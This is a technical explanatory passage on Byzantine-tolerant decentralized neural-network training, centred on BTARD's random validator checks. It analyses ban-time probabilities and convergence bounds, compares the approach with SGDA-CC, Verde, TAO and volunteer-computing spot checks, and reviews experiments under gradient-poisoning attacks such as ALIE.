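BTARD peers therefore collect all accusations and removal requests during a step and process them together at the end. They handle ACCUSE messages before ELIMINATE messages, and sort each type by the sender's public key, then the target's. Once they ban a peer, they ignore all remaining messages from or against it. If B comes first, the peers remove A and B and discard the requests naming C and D.

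The rule also helps when many honest peers complain about one attacker. If A withholds its slices from all nine honest peers, each of them may offer to leave to remove A. The peers accept the first offer in the sorted list and ignore the other eight. Moore and colleagues use the term "flypaper attack" for an attempt to provoke many sacrifices at once. In their networks, each node waits a random time before making an offer, and the others accept the offer with the earliest timestamp. BTARD doesn't need clocks or random delays because its peers already work in steps.

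Peers process accusations before removal requests so that a caught attacker can't get its accuser removed in the same step. Suppose validator V accuses A, and A requests the removal of both itself and V during that step. The peers settle the accusation, ban A, and ignore its request. If they processed the request first, they would lose V as well. A might still get an honest V removed if it learned from the draw that V would check it and got its request into an earlier batch than V's accusation.

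This procedure requires every honest peer to receive the same messages before processing them. Moore and colleagues note that if the network splits into parts that cannot communicate, a single attacker can get one honest node removed along with itself in each part. They suggest reinstating all but one of these honest nodes once the parts reconnect. BTARD has no such remedy and assumes that a message received by one honest peer eventually reaches all the others.

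### Removing both the checker and the checked

*Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) introduced a later method, SGDA-CC, which uses mutual removal for every failed check. It is designed for problems that minimize a value over some variables and maximize it over others, as when two networks are trained against each other. A trusted server collects and averages the workers' gradients. At each step, it also picks m workers at random to recompute the previous gradients of m others. The server compares each recomputed gradient with the original and, if they differ, removes both the checker and the worker it checked.

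The server does not compute gradients itself, so when two workers' results differ, it cannot determine which one is wrong. At least one of the workers must be an attacker, because two honest workers would have obtained the same result from the same seed. The server bans both without anyone else recomputing the gradient, so each mismatch removes at least one attacker and at most one honest worker, as in ELIMINATE.

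But an honest checker that catches an attacker must leave along with it, whereas an honest accuser in BTARD stays. An attacker that the server picks as a checker can also deliberately send a wrong answer to remove an honest worker. With 9 honest workers and 7 attackers, only 2 honest workers may remain. The same could happen in BTARD if every attacker used ELIMINATE, but BTARD loses no honest peers when attackers are caught through ACCUSE.

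The potential losses appear in the convergence bound that Tupitsa and colleagues prove. In ordinary parallel training, the noise in the average shrinks in proportion to the number of workers. Their bound instead contains a term proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n - 2B - m}$$

where B is the number of attackers, written b elsewhere. The denominator is the number of honest workers certain to be computing gradients after B exchanges, with m workers busy checking. For 16 workers, 7 attackers and one checker it is 1, so the bound guarantees no more noise reduction than a single worker would provide. With two checkers it is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

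Part of the proof also assumes that attackers make up no more than a quarter of the workers, so it doesn't cover the case of 7 attackers among 16 workers. The rule does much less harm when there are few attackers. In the paper's neural-network test, 4 of the 20 workers were attackers, so at least 12 of the 16 honest workers would remain in the worst case. SGDA-CC had the lowest error of the four methods compared, and a momentum-based method was close behind.

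If the server can do some of the computing itself, it doesn't have to ban honest workers. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (2025) describes a central node that gives each sub-task to several workers. The node first eliminates any workers whose value too few others share, without computing any sub-tasks itself. It then computes the sub-task with the most disagreement, eliminates the workers whose answers were wrong, and repeats the process. The node must be trusted, and it must be powerful enough to compute the disputed sub-tasks.

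### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

A referee can settle a dispute with far less computing power if the two parties first find the step where their calculations diverge. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) outlines the general method. If two parties start from the same state and reach different results, there must be a step where they agree on the input but not on the output. The referee can find that step among a million in about 20 rounds by repeatedly halving the disputed stretch, and then has to run only that step. Some blockchain systems, such as Arbitrum and Optimism, accept results by default and use this method when somebody challenges one.

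*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to neural networks. A client pays two or more trainers to run the same training. If their results agree, the client accepts them. If the results differ, a referee, who may be the client, looks for the first training step on which the trainers disagree.

The trainers hash the model's state at only some steps, because hashing a large model after every step would take too long. Suppose a run has 8,000 steps and each trainer records 20 evenly spaced hashes. The referee finds the first pair of hashes that differ, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The trainers repeat those steps and record 20 new hashes, which narrows it to 20 steps, and one more round leaves a single step. With 20 hashes per round, the trainers repeat less than 6% of the run in total. With 100, they repeat less than 1.1%, but storing the saved states of an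 8-billion-parameter model takes a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

A single step may still be too large for the referee, so the trainers divide it into operators, such as individual matrix multiplications. For each operator, they hash a record of its type, its connections to other operators, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee compares the two lists of hashes to find the first operator whose records differ. Each trainer has already given a hash for the whole step that combines all these records, so it cannot change them at this stage.

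What the referee does next depends on how the two records differ:

- If they describe different operators or connections, the referee compares them with the model that the client specified.
- If the inputs differ, the referee traces the disputed input to its source. This is either the state at the start of the step or an earlier operator, and the trainers have already agreed on both.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee obtains the inputs and carries out the operator itself.

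The referee needs to do some of the model's arithmetic only when the disagreement is about outputs. According to Arun and colleagues, this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The comparison works only if honest trainers get bit-for-bit identical results, which Verde ensures with specially written operators.

The referee has to be neutral, but most of the trainers can be dishonest. If only one of ten trainers is honest, the referee still accepts the correct result and exposes the other nine. If all ten are dishonest and give different results, the referee exposes nine of them but accepts the tenth's false result. If all ten give the same false result, no dispute arises and the client accepts it. The client must therefore choose trainers who are unlikely to collude, and pay for at least two full runs.

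Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, narrow disputes in a similar way but allow for small rounding differences between machines. They developed and tested it on the outputs of trained models. A provider deposits money and publishes a result, which becomes final unless somebody challenges it within a set time. If a challenge narrows the dispute to one operator, a test that takes little computation can reject any error too large for rounding to explain. The test's error limit is loose, and when TAO relied on it alone, up to 2.4% of attacks on one language model succeeded. None succeeded under tighter limits measured on real hardware, but a small committee has to apply those limits by vote, so the system again needs an honest majority, this time within the committee.

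BTARD has no neutral referee, so each peer judges an accusation itself. An accusation already concerns one peer's gradient at one step, so the peers don't have to search a long run for the disputed step. They could narrow the dispute further and recompute only a single operator, but the validator and the target would then have to hash and publish their intermediate results. This would save little computation, because there are at most b accusations in a whole run.

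## How the number of validators sets the chance of being caught

A justified accusation always removes an attacker. But a false gradient leads to an accusation only if the draw assigns an honest validator to the peer that sent it, because dishonest validators approve their colluders' work. The chance of this depends on the number of peers n, the number of attackers b and, above all, the number of validators m.

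### The chance at a single step

Suppose attacker A sends a false gradient. The draw names m targets among the n peers, so A is a target with probability m/n. Its validator is equally likely to be any of the other n − 1 peers, and n − b of them are honest. The chance p that an honest validator checks A is therefore

$$p = \frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{n-b}{n-1}$$

Suppose there are 16 peers, 7 of them attackers, and one validator per step. An attacker A is then checked at one step in 16 on average. Nine of the other 15 peers are honest, so the chance that A's validator is honest is 9/15. The chance that an honest validator checks A at a given step is therefore p = 1/16 × 9/15 = 0.0375, or about one in 27. A second validator doubles p to 0.075.

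The formula counts validators among the possible targets, although a peer that spends a step validating computes no gradient for others to check. If the draw excluded validators, the other peers would be targets slightly more often, and p would rise from 0.0375 to about 0.04.

The number of attackers affects p less than the number of validators does. A lone attacker among 16 peers has a 0.0625 chance of being caught for each false gradient, because every possible validator is honest. Six accomplices reduce that chance to 0.0375. As long as most peers are honest, accomplices cannot reduce it by more than half.

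The chance p of catching a false gradient rises in proportion to the number of validators. Validators and their targets must all be different peers, so at most half the group can validate. With eight validators among 16 peers, p is 0.3. Even this maximum number of validators would miss 7 out of 10 false gradients, so BTARD has to rely on catching attackers over many steps.

### How many false gradients get through

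The draw comes after the gradient hashes, so every false gradient has the same chance p of being caught. A therefore sends 1/p false gradients on average before the peers ban it, including the one that gets it caught. This average is 26.7 with one validator and 13.3 with two.

These are averages, and luck matters a good deal. With one validator, about half of all attackers would be caught within 19 false gradients, but one in ten would still be uncaught after 60.

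Attacking rarely does not raise the average. If A plans to send k false gradients over the whole run, the expected number it actually sends is

$$1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots + (1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^k}{p} < \frac{1}{p}$$

because it sends each one only if it has survived all those before. An attacker that cheats once every 1,000 steps in a run of 25,000 steps plans 25 false gradients. It has a 38% chance of reaching the end of the run without a ban, but it sends only about 16 on average. Random checks therefore don't guarantee that the peers will find every attacker. They limit how much false work an attacker can expect to contribute, however it spaces its attacks.

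If other attackers leave the run first, the limit tightens, because A has fewer accomplices and the validators have fewer peers to search. If A is the only attacker among ten remaining peers, p is 0.1 and A can expect to send ten false gradients.

The limit doesn't depend on when the attacks come, so a run is vulnerable near its end. If all seven attackers behave until the last few steps and then cheat together, the validators have little time to find them and the model has little time to recover. CenteredClip is then the main protection. Many runs also lower the step size γ towards zero near the end, which shrinks the effect of late attacks. Gorbunov and colleagues did this in their image-classification tests.

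### How long it takes to ban all the attackers

If all seven attackers cheat at every step, the single validator exposes one of them whenever it is honest and its target is an attacker. The probability of this is 9/16 × 7/15 = 0.2625, so the first ban comes after 3.8 steps on average. The general formula for the wait is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{b\,(n-b)}$$

Each ban reduces both n and b by one, and the nine honest peers stay.

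| Attackers left | Peers left | Chance of a ban at each step | Average wait for the next ban, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16 | 0.263 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.257 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 14 | 0.247 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.231 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.205 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.164 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.100 | 10.0 |

The waits add up to about 37 steps, with a standard deviation of about 14. The wait for the last attacker makes up more than a quarter of the total, because the validator has to find that attacker among ten peers. With two validators, the same calculation gives about 18 steps. Both predictions are well below the 150 steps that the bans usually took in the experiments.

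During those 37 steps, the seven attackers send about 124 false gradients in total. They could instead take turns, each starting to cheat only after the peers ban the previous one. With one validator, the expected total would still be about 124, because the attackers send the same number of false gradients per ban, on average, either way. But the attack would last about 124 steps, with one false gradient in each. Which plan does more harm depends on the averaging rule. CenteredClip limits the influence of one false vector more effectively than the combined influence of seven, whereas a plain average lets even one attacker do serious damage.

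### Why larger groups need more validators

For large groups, p is close to (m/n)(1 − δ), where δ = b/n is the attackers' share. If the group grows while m and δ stay the same, p shrinks in inverse proportion to n. The next table compares a single validator with one validator for every 16 peers, with δ fixed at 7/16.

| Peers | Attackers | Validators | p | False gradients per attacker, at most | Steps to ban all attackers |
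|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 1 | 0.0375 | 27 | 37 |
| 64 | 28 | 1 | 0.0089 | 112 | 204 |
| 64 | 28 | 4 | 0.036 | 28 | about 51 |
| 160 | 70 | 1 | 0.0035 | 283 | 597 |
| 160 | 70 | 10 | 0.035 | 28 | about 60 |

With a single validator, each attacker in a group of 160 can send about ten times as many false gradients before being caught as in a group of 16. If the ratio of validators to peers stays constant as the group grows, each attacker can send about 28. Peers could get the same ratio by checking everyone at occasional random steps instead of checking a few peers at every step.

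Banning every attacker still takes somewhat longer in the larger groups, even at a constant ratio, because the last of 70 attackers to be caught is likely to survive longer than the last of 7. The total time grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attackers.

A single validator also becomes more effective as bans shrink the group, since it then makes up a larger share of the peers. The protocol is therefore weakest at the start of an attack, when all the attackers are still in the run.

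### Spot checks in volunteer computing

Volunteer computing projects had to deal with dishonest workers long before people trained neural networks collaboratively. In *Volunteer Computing*, Sarmenta (2001) analysed a trusted server that hands out independent tasks, such as rendering parts of an image, to volunteers over the internet. With probability q, the server gives a volunteer a task whose answer it already knows or will check. If the answer is wrong, the server blacklists the volunteer and also discards all their earlier results, a step Sarmenta calls backtracking.

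Because of backtracking, a saboteur's wrong answers count only if it survives to the end of the batch of tasks. If it cheats on a share s of its k tasks, it survives with probability (1 − qs)ᵏ, so the expected number of wrong answers that the server finally accepts from it is

$$k\,s\,(1-qs)^k$$

Suppose that q is 10% and k is 100. A saboteur that cheats on every task is almost certain to fail a check, and only 0.003 of its wrong answers survive on average. If it cheats on 1% of its tasks, it plans only one wrong answer, and 0.9 survive. The most damaging rate lies in between, at about 10%, where 3.7 survive. In general the worst rate is s = 1/(q(k + 1)), or about 1/q wrong answers in total. Even then, the expected number that survive stays below

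$$\frac{1}{qe}, \qquad e \approx 2.718$$

however long the batch is. Longer batches dilute these few errors. If 20% of the volunteers are saboteurs, the server would accept about 20% wrong answers without checks. With 100 tasks per volunteer and the same 10% of checks, Sarmenta's bound puts the share below 1%.

BTARD has the corresponding limit 1/p, without the factor of e, because its peers cannot discard what a banned attacker has already sent. Each false gradient changes the weights used to compute every later gradient. To undo the damage, the peers would have to restore a copy of the model saved before the attack and repeat all the training since. If they could do this without extra computation, the worst case of 26.7 false gradients per attacker would fall to about 9.8.

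Sarmenta also considered saboteurs that leave early and rejoin under a new name to avoid the blacklist. If each identity stays for only l tasks, the share of wrong answers can approach f/(ql), where f is the share of saboteurs and q is the checking rate. With 20% saboteurs, a 10% checking rate and identities that last 20 tasks, the share can approach 10%, and increasing the batch length no longer reduces it. BTARD's limit likewise applies to each identity, not to the person behind it.

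A volunteer that has passed many checks is less likely to be a saboteur, and a server can use this to save work. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* describes a server that estimates the probability that each answer is correct and repeats a task only until that probability is high enough. Answers from volunteers with a good record need fewer repeats. In simulations with 200 workers, 20% of them saboteurs, this method reduced wrong answers to one in a million while making the computation about three times slower. Majority voting alone would have made it more than 32 times slower.

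In BTARD, a peer that has passed every check for 10,000 steps is as likely to be checked next as any other. This wastes some checks on reliable peers, but attackers gain nothing by building up a good record before they cheat. Sarmenta raised this strategy as a possible problem for credibility estimates and suggested giving less credit to results that arrive late in a batch. The analysis of spot checks also assumed that each saboteur cheats at a constant rate and decides independently of the others. The limit of 1/p holds without either assumption, because every false gradient has at least a probability p of being caught, whatever the attackers have agreed.

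### The number of validators in the convergence bounds

The limit on false gradients is also the main step in the proof that BTARD's training converges. Gorbunov and colleagues bound the number of steps K needed until the squared length of the gradient, averaged over the run, is expected to be at most ε². For problems that need not be convex, and leaving out constant factors, the bound is

$$K \sim \frac{L\Delta_0}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{L\Delta_0\sigma^2}{n\varepsilon^4} + A$$

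where L measures how quickly the gradient can change as the weights change, Δ₀ is the gap between the model's starting error and the lowest possible error, and σ² is again the variance of the gradient noise. The first two terms also appear in the bound for ordinary parallel training with only honest peers. The attack adds the third term:

$$A = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n\delta\sigma^2}{m\varepsilon^2} & \text{if the peers know how many attackers are active at each step} \\[2ex] \dfrac{n^2\delta\sigma^2}{m\varepsilon^2} & \text{if they do not} \end{cases}$$

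Both versions follow from counting false gradients. The proof takes p to be about m/n, so each attacker sends about n/m false gradients, and the b attackers together send about bn/m. If the peers know how many attackers are active, they can set the clipping radius to match, which limits the damage from each false gradient to the order of σ²/n. The total damage is then (bn/m)(σ²/n), which equals nδσ²/m because b = nδ. Averaged over K steps, it falls below ε² once K exceeds nδσ²/(mε²).

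If the peers don't know the number of attackers, the proof uses a plain average with only the majority vote for protection. A single attacker can then do damage of the order of σ² in one step, as much as several attackers together. The total damage therefore depends on how many steps contain at least one false gradient, which can be up to bn/m if the attackers take turns. This makes the total (bn/m)σ², n times larger than when the number of attackers is known.

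These formulas leave out constants that change the comparison. The constant is about 4,043 in the first case, mostly because the guarantee for CenteredClip is loose, and about 42 in the second. With 100 peers, 9 attackers and one validator, the attack terms differ by a factor of 100 without the constants, but with them the plain average has a slightly lower bound on the damage. Knowing the number of attackers therefore improves the guarantee only in larger groups, although it may help more in practice than the loose constant implies.

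In both cases, doubling the number of validators halves the attack term. If m grows in proportion to n, the term stays constant in the first case and grows only in proportion to n in the second. Validators also limit how often attackers can use the majority vote to make everyone repeat an aggregation. Gorbunov and colleagues put the average number of repeats over the whole run at no more than the order of bn/m. For 200 peers with 18 attackers, bn/m is 3,600 with one validator and 360 with ten.

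### Why the attack term fades at high accuracy

Each time ε halves, the attack term shrinks to a quarter of its former size relative to the second term in the bound, which comes from ordinary gradient noise. When the peers don't know the number of attackers, the attack term is the smaller of the two if

$$\varepsilon^2 < \frac{m L \Delta_0}{n^3\delta}$$

Training to high accuracy requires many small steps to average out the gradient noise. The attackers can expect to send the same number of false gradients however long the run is, and each one moves the weights in proportion to the step size, so they do less total harm in a longer run with smaller steps. The noise in honest workers' gradients lasts the whole run, so at high enough accuracy it determines how many steps are needed, and BTARD needs about as many as training without attackers.

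The condition can be very hard to meet in large groups. If the number of peers n doubles while m and δ stay the same, the ε² at which the attack term stops dominating falls to an eighth of its previous value. If m doubles too, it falls to a quarter.

The effect also depends on how often the gradient noise takes extreme values. In the BTARD variant for noise with frequent extremes, honest peers also clip their own gradients before sending them. When the problem is convex and the peers know the number of active attackers, Gorbunov and colleagues show that this variant needs a number of steps of the order of

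$$\varepsilon^{-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}}\left(1 + \left(\frac{n\sqrt{\delta}}{m}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}}\right)$$

where α is greater than 1 and at most 2, and smaller values allow more extreme noise. The attack now multiplies the length of the run by the same factor at every accuracy, so its effect never fades. Validators matter more here too. With α = 2, 100 peers and 9 attackers, the attack part of the factor is 900 with one validator and 9 with ten. These figures omit constants and describe a worst case, so they are more useful for comparing values of m than for predicting the length of a real run.

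### Where the proofs fall short of the tests

The convergence theorems apply only if b ≤ 0.1(n − m) and m ≤ (n − 2b)/2, where n is the number of peers, b the number of attackers and m the number of validators. With 16 peers and one validator, the first condition allows only one attacker, but the main tests had seven. Covering seven attackers with one validator would require at least 71 peers. The tests with seven attackers among 16 peers also break the second condition when they use two validators.

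The formula for p doesn't depend on either condition, so the predicted ban times still apply to the tests. But with so many attackers, the theorems don't guarantee anything about how much damage the false gradients do before the bans or how well the model recovers afterwards, so the evidence on both has to come from experiments.

One step in the proofs is also slightly wrong. Gorbunov and colleagues start from a detection chance of at least m(1 − δ)/n, using the current numbers of peers and attackers, and then replace it with m/n, using the original n. This overstates the chance at the start of the run, because 1 − δ is less than 1 whenever there are attackers. With 7 attackers among 16 peers and one validator, m(1 − δ)/n is 0.035, while m/n is 0.0625. The first value reaches 0.0625 only after four attackers have gone.

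This hardly affects the theorems. They assume that at most a tenth of the peers are attackers, so the true chance is at least 0.9m/n, and the attackers can send at most about 11% more false gradients than the proof allows. The bounds leave out such constant factors anyway. But the difference matters when predicting what happens with 7 attackers among 16 peers, because using m/n would give 16 false gradients per attacker instead of 27.

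### The role of checkers in SGDA-CC

The later method SGDA-CC, in which a server removes both the validator and the worker it checked whenever a check fails, depends on m in nearly the same way. Tupitsa and colleagues also estimate that an honest worker checks each attacker with a probability of about m/n at each step. The attack term in their bound is proportional to nB/m, where B is the number of attackers.

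In the basic version of SGDA-CC, the attack term does not fade at high accuracy. The errors from honest noise and from the attack both shrink in proportion to the step size, so smaller steps leave their ratio almost unchanged. Tupitsa and colleagues point out that the resulting guarantee is worse than for a single machine training alone. They therefore run the method in stages. Each stage starts from the previous result, and later stages use smaller steps. The number of steps that depend on noise and attacks then becomes

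$$\frac{\sigma^2}{(n-2B-m)\,\mu\varepsilon} + \frac{nB\sigma}{m\sqrt{\mu\varepsilon}}$$

where μ is again the curvature of the problem and ε is now the squared distance from the solution. Halving ε doubles the noise term but multiplies the attack term by only about 1.4, so the attack fades as it does in BTARD.

Increasing m shrinks the attack term in this formula because more checkers catch attackers sooner, but it raises the noise term because fewer workers are left to average out the noise. One of the paper's experiments had 150 workers, 20 attackers and a single checker, which gives p = 0.0058 and allows each attacker up to about 170 false gradients on average. With ten checkers, the attack term would fall to a tenth, while the noise term would rise by only 9%.

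## What experiments with one, two and four validators found

Gorbunov and colleagues tested BTARD with nearly half the peers as attackers, first on an image task and then on a language model, because the formula for p and the convergence theorems can't show whether a model recovers under those conditions.

### Seven attackers among sixteen peers

In the image test, 16 peers trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. Each peer processed eight images per step. Without attacks, the network classified 93.5% of the test images correctly. Gorbunov and colleagues chose a well-tuned setup to see how much an attack reduced accuracy.

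Seven of the peers were attackers. They followed the protocol until step 1,000, then all began the same attack and repeated it at every step until the others banned them. The draw picked one validator per step, and an attacker that became a validator never accused anyone. The researchers ran each experiment five times and recorded the mean and range of accuracy over at least 2,000 steps after the last ban.

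The experiments used a strong clip, τ = 1, and a weak one, τ = 10. By the paper's estimate of τ·b/n, seven attackers can shift a slice's average in one pass by at most 0.44 with the strong clip and 4.4 with the weak one. The strong clip shortened about half of the honest slices, so a typical honest slice must lie about 1 away from the average. With the weak clip, attackers can move the average more than four times that distance.

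When nobody attacked, the model learned as fast with clipping as with a plain average and ended with slightly lower accuracy. With τ = 10, the difference was too small to distinguish from random variation.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same attacks against a plain average, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, and CenteredClip on a trusted server. None of these methods bans anyone, and most of the attacks defeated them. BTARD with the strong clip and one validator recovered from every attack except ALIE, in which attackers keep their gradients within the normal spread. With two validators, it recovered from ALIE too.

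Among the cruder attacks, random direction and sign flipping reduced accuracy the most. Label flipping did less harm, and delayed gradients had almost no visible effect, presumably because a gradient from 1,000 steps earlier still points in a roughly useful direction.

An early version of the paper left out ALIE and inner product manipulation. Gorbunov and colleagues argued that these attacks are designed to evade checks on the size and variance of gradients, and BTARD doesn't use such checks. When they later added both attacks, ALIE was the one that a single validator could not handle.

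### Why ALIE needed a second validator

Clipping works best against very long vectors. A sign-flipping attacker multiplies its gradient by 1,000, and the clip removes nearly all of the extra length. With 7 attackers among 16 peers, an ALIE vector is only about 1.15 times as far from the honest average as a typical honest gradient, so the clip barely shortens it. The honest gradients scatter in different directions and largely cancel, while the seven ALIE vectors all shift the average in the same direction.

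A stronger clip also makes matters worse by bringing CenteredClip closer to the geometric median. A rough calculation that assumes independent noise in a very large number of coordinates puts the geometric median almost exactly on the attackers' vector. The plain average moves less than half as far, and CenteredClip with τ = 1 falls between the two.

A second validator doesn't improve the average, but it should halve the time the attackers have. The formula predicts the peers will ban all seven in about 18 steps instead of 37. This matters particularly for ALIE because the attackers push the weights in much the same direction at every step, so the small errors add up.

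The right number of validators therefore depends on the clipping radius τ. A small τ protects the model from crude attacks but leaves it more exposed to subtle ones, so the peers need more validators to end those attacks quickly.

### Later, rarer and fewer attacks

Gorbunov and colleagues repeated the image test with three changes, one at a time. In the first, the attackers waited until step 10,000, when the model was closer to its final accuracy. The results resembled those for attacks that began at step 1,000, and the strong clip with two validators was again enough against every attack.

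In the second variant, the seven attackers cheated only every tenth step. Nine out of ten checks found nothing wrong, so the attacks lasted about ten times as long. But the peak damage was smaller, because the model had nine honest steps to recover from each attack. One validator was enough against every attack, including ALIE, with either clipping radius. Spreading out false gradients doesn't let an attacker send more of them, and this test suggests it also makes them less harmful.

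The third variant had only 3 attackers among the 16 peers, who again cheated at every step. All the attacks did much less damage, and one validator was enough with either radius. The smaller number of attackers probably explains most of this, because the peers would not have banned them much sooner. The formula predicts 28 steps to ban all three, compared with 37 to ban all seven. But the three would send only about 49 false gradients, compared with 124, and could not outweigh the 13 honest peers at any step.

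The researchers also tested stopping CenteredClip early. With τ = 1 and no attackers, 50 passes were always enough to reach their tolerance. Below that, the fewer passes they allowed, the lower the final accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues had found that a single pass was often enough, but that does not seem to hold for BTARD with a strong clip. The accuracy loss is a second reason, besides the inner-product test, for aggregators to finish the calculation.

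### Training a language model

In the second set of tests, Gorbunov and colleagues trained ALBERT-large, a language model that learns by filling in masked words and judging whether two passages are in the right order. It reuses the same weights in every layer, so it has only about 18 million of them and its gradients are quick to send. The peers were 16 rented machines with one graphics card each, and together they processed 4,096 text sequences per step. Seven were attackers, and there was one validator.

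The attacks included sign flipping, random direction and label flipping, and began at step 1,000 or 5,000. The researchers did not report delayed gradients, which they had found completely ineffective, and also left out ALIE and inner product manipulation.

Without attacks, neither of the two clipping radii, 0.5 and 0.125, noticeably slowed training. Under attack, the model recovered much faster with the smaller radius. This is limited evidence for strong clipping, because all three attacks were of the kind that strong clipping handles well. The experiments did not include ALIE, the attack that had exposed its weakness in the image test.

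Some attacks raised the model's error sharply, but training brought it back down much faster than it would have for a new model with the same error. Gorbunov and colleagues hypothesize that the attacks mostly damage the last layers, which turn what the model has learned into predictions, and leave the rest largely intact. The optimizer may also have helped. The peers used LAMB, which scales each layer's update to the size of that layer's weights, so a huge false gradient can point the update in the wrong direction but cannot make it extremely large.

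The largest test used 64 machines, as many as the researchers could get, with 31 attackers and four validators. This kept one validator per 16 machines but raised the attackers' share from 44% to 48%. Each machine processed a quarter as many sequences as before, so the total per step stayed the same.

Because of the expense, the researchers tried only the two most damaging attacks and ran each once. Sign flipping, which began at step 5,000, did its greatest damage about 20 steps later. The random direction attack, which began at step 1,000, had a weaker but longer effect. In both runs, the peers banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and after about 150 steps the model's error had returned to what it would have been without an attack.

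The early peak is expected if the harm depends on the attackers' share of the group. By the formula, only about 12 of the 31 attackers should remain after 20 steps, making up roughly a quarter of the peers still in the run. The model can then begin to recover well before the last attacker is banned.

Gorbunov and colleagues also report that in both the image test and the language-model test with 16 peers, the longest recovery took less than a thirtieth of the training time. For the image test, that is fewer than about 830 of the 25,000 steps. In the variant with three attackers, 1% of the training time, or 250 steps, was enough for recovery.

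### Measured and predicted ban times

The bans took longer than the formula predicts. In the image test, the peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps of the start of an attack, while the predicted average is 37. With 64 machines, the bans took 100 to 150 steps, while the predicted average is about 51.

For the image test, 150 steps is an upper limit, not an average, so some runs may have come close to the prediction. But if the formula were right, only about one run in a thousand would take longer than 100 steps, and 150 would be an unusually high limit to report. Bad luck is an even less likely explanation for the larger test, where both runs took 100 steps or more. If the formula were right, each run would have had well under a 1% chance of taking that long.

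Gorbunov and colleagues do not explain the gap, since they never calculate an expected ban time. Dishonest validators cannot account for it, because the formula already assumes that they approve everything. The delay between a false gradient and its check cannot account for it either, because it would add only a step or two to the total.

The software used in the tests may have kept drawing validators and targets from the original list of peers, a conjecture that fits both sets of figures. The formula assumes that the draw includes only peers still in the run. With the original list, some draws would pick a banned peer and produce no useful check, so the remaining attackers would not be checked more often as the group shrank.

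| | 16 peers, 7 attackers, 1 validator | 64 peers, 31 attackers, 4 validators |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted average | 37 steps | 51 steps |
| Reported | Usually within 150 steps | 100 to 150 steps |
| Predicted average if the draw still includes banned peers | 69 steps | 123 steps |

Under this assumption, about 98% of the runs with 16 peers would finish within 150 steps, which fits well with "usually". The prediction for 64 peers is in the middle of the reported range. But the assumption is only a guess, and BTARD's formal algorithm removes banned peers from the group. The code is public, so someone could check the assumption.

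The difference matters when choosing the number of validators. If the draws did include banned peers, the seven attackers in the image test would have sent about 187 false gradients on average instead of 124. The model would then have recovered from a heavier attack than the formula implies, and software that removes banned peers from the list should do better with the same number of validators.

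### Tests of SGDA-CC

Tupitsa and colleagues tested random checks without clipping. In their method, SGDA-CC, the server takes a plain average of the workers' gradients and accepts it only if it is close enough to most of them. Otherwise, all the workers draw new examples and try again. The method therefore relies more on the random checks than BTARD does.

Most of the tests used a small mathematical game with 50 variables, in which half the variables are adjusted to lower a value and the other half to raise it. One worker per step checked another. The largest version had 150 workers and 20 attackers, so an attacker's chance of being caught at any step was under 0.6%. The attackers reversed their gradients, sent random noise, or used inner product manipulation or ALIE. SGDA-CC and a related method with checks still came closer to the solution than the methods without checks.

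In a smaller experiment, with 4 attackers among 20 workers, only one attacker cheated at each step. Tupitsa and colleagues consider this the attackers' best strategy against random checks because it maximizes the expected number of steps under attack. The methods with checks again did better than the strongest method without them, which used momentum. In the BTARD tests, by contrast, all attackers cheated at the same steps.

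The two neural-network tests were closer to practical use. In the first, 20 workers trained a network to recognize handwritten digits while a second set of variables adjusted the images to make the task harder. The results are averages over three runs of 50 passes through the data each. As mentioned earlier, SGDA-CC had the lowest error, with momentum close behind. Momentum needs no recomputation, so the narrow margin suggests that checks add little in an easy task with few attackers.

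In the second test, ten workers, two of them attackers, trained a pair of networks on CIFAR-10. One network generated images and the other tried to tell them from real photographs. Tupitsa and colleagues compared SGDA-CC with robust averaging based on the geometric median. The checks improved the generated images most under ALIE, which agrees with the BTARD finding that this attack is especially effective against median-like rules. Without attacks, the checks slowed learning only slightly. The researchers ran this test only once because it required so much computing, so it doesn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

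The second test also shows that validators can check the combined result of several training steps, not just a single gradient. Each worker took several steps on its own with Adam, a common optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients, and sent the accumulated change. To check it, another worker had to restore the earlier state of the model and the optimizer and repeat all the steps.

### Attacks and models the tests did not cover

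All six attacks on BTARD falsify gradients rather than averages, and the dishonest validators stayed silent instead of making false accusations. The tests therefore provide good evidence about the random checks and the clipping, but very little about the inner-product test, the majority vote or the removal procedures. The case for those parts still depends on the proofs.

The attackers also followed fixed scripts. They started at a set step and used one attack until the peers banned them, without adjusting to the bans. None waited until the last few hundred steps, when the model would have the least time to recover. The threat model assumes that attackers know the defence, and such attackers could presumably do more harm than these did.

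The models in these experiments are small by current standards. The 8.6-billion-parameter model that Avraham and colleagues trained on contributors' machines is nearly 500 times as large as ALBERT-large. Every BTARD peer holds a full copy of the model, and a model of that size may not fit on one volunteer's machine. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) says that decentralized methods can tolerate Byzantine peers with surprisingly little overhead, but that these methods do not extend to training in which the machines divide the model among themselves.

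The evidence also comes from one line of research, since Gorbunov co-wrote both papers. Later work has mostly turned to other settings. *Go With The Flow* (2025), which deals with machines that drop out of a run, calls research on decentralized training of large language models with Byzantine nodes "non-existent". That is accurate only if ALBERT-large is too small to count as a large language model.

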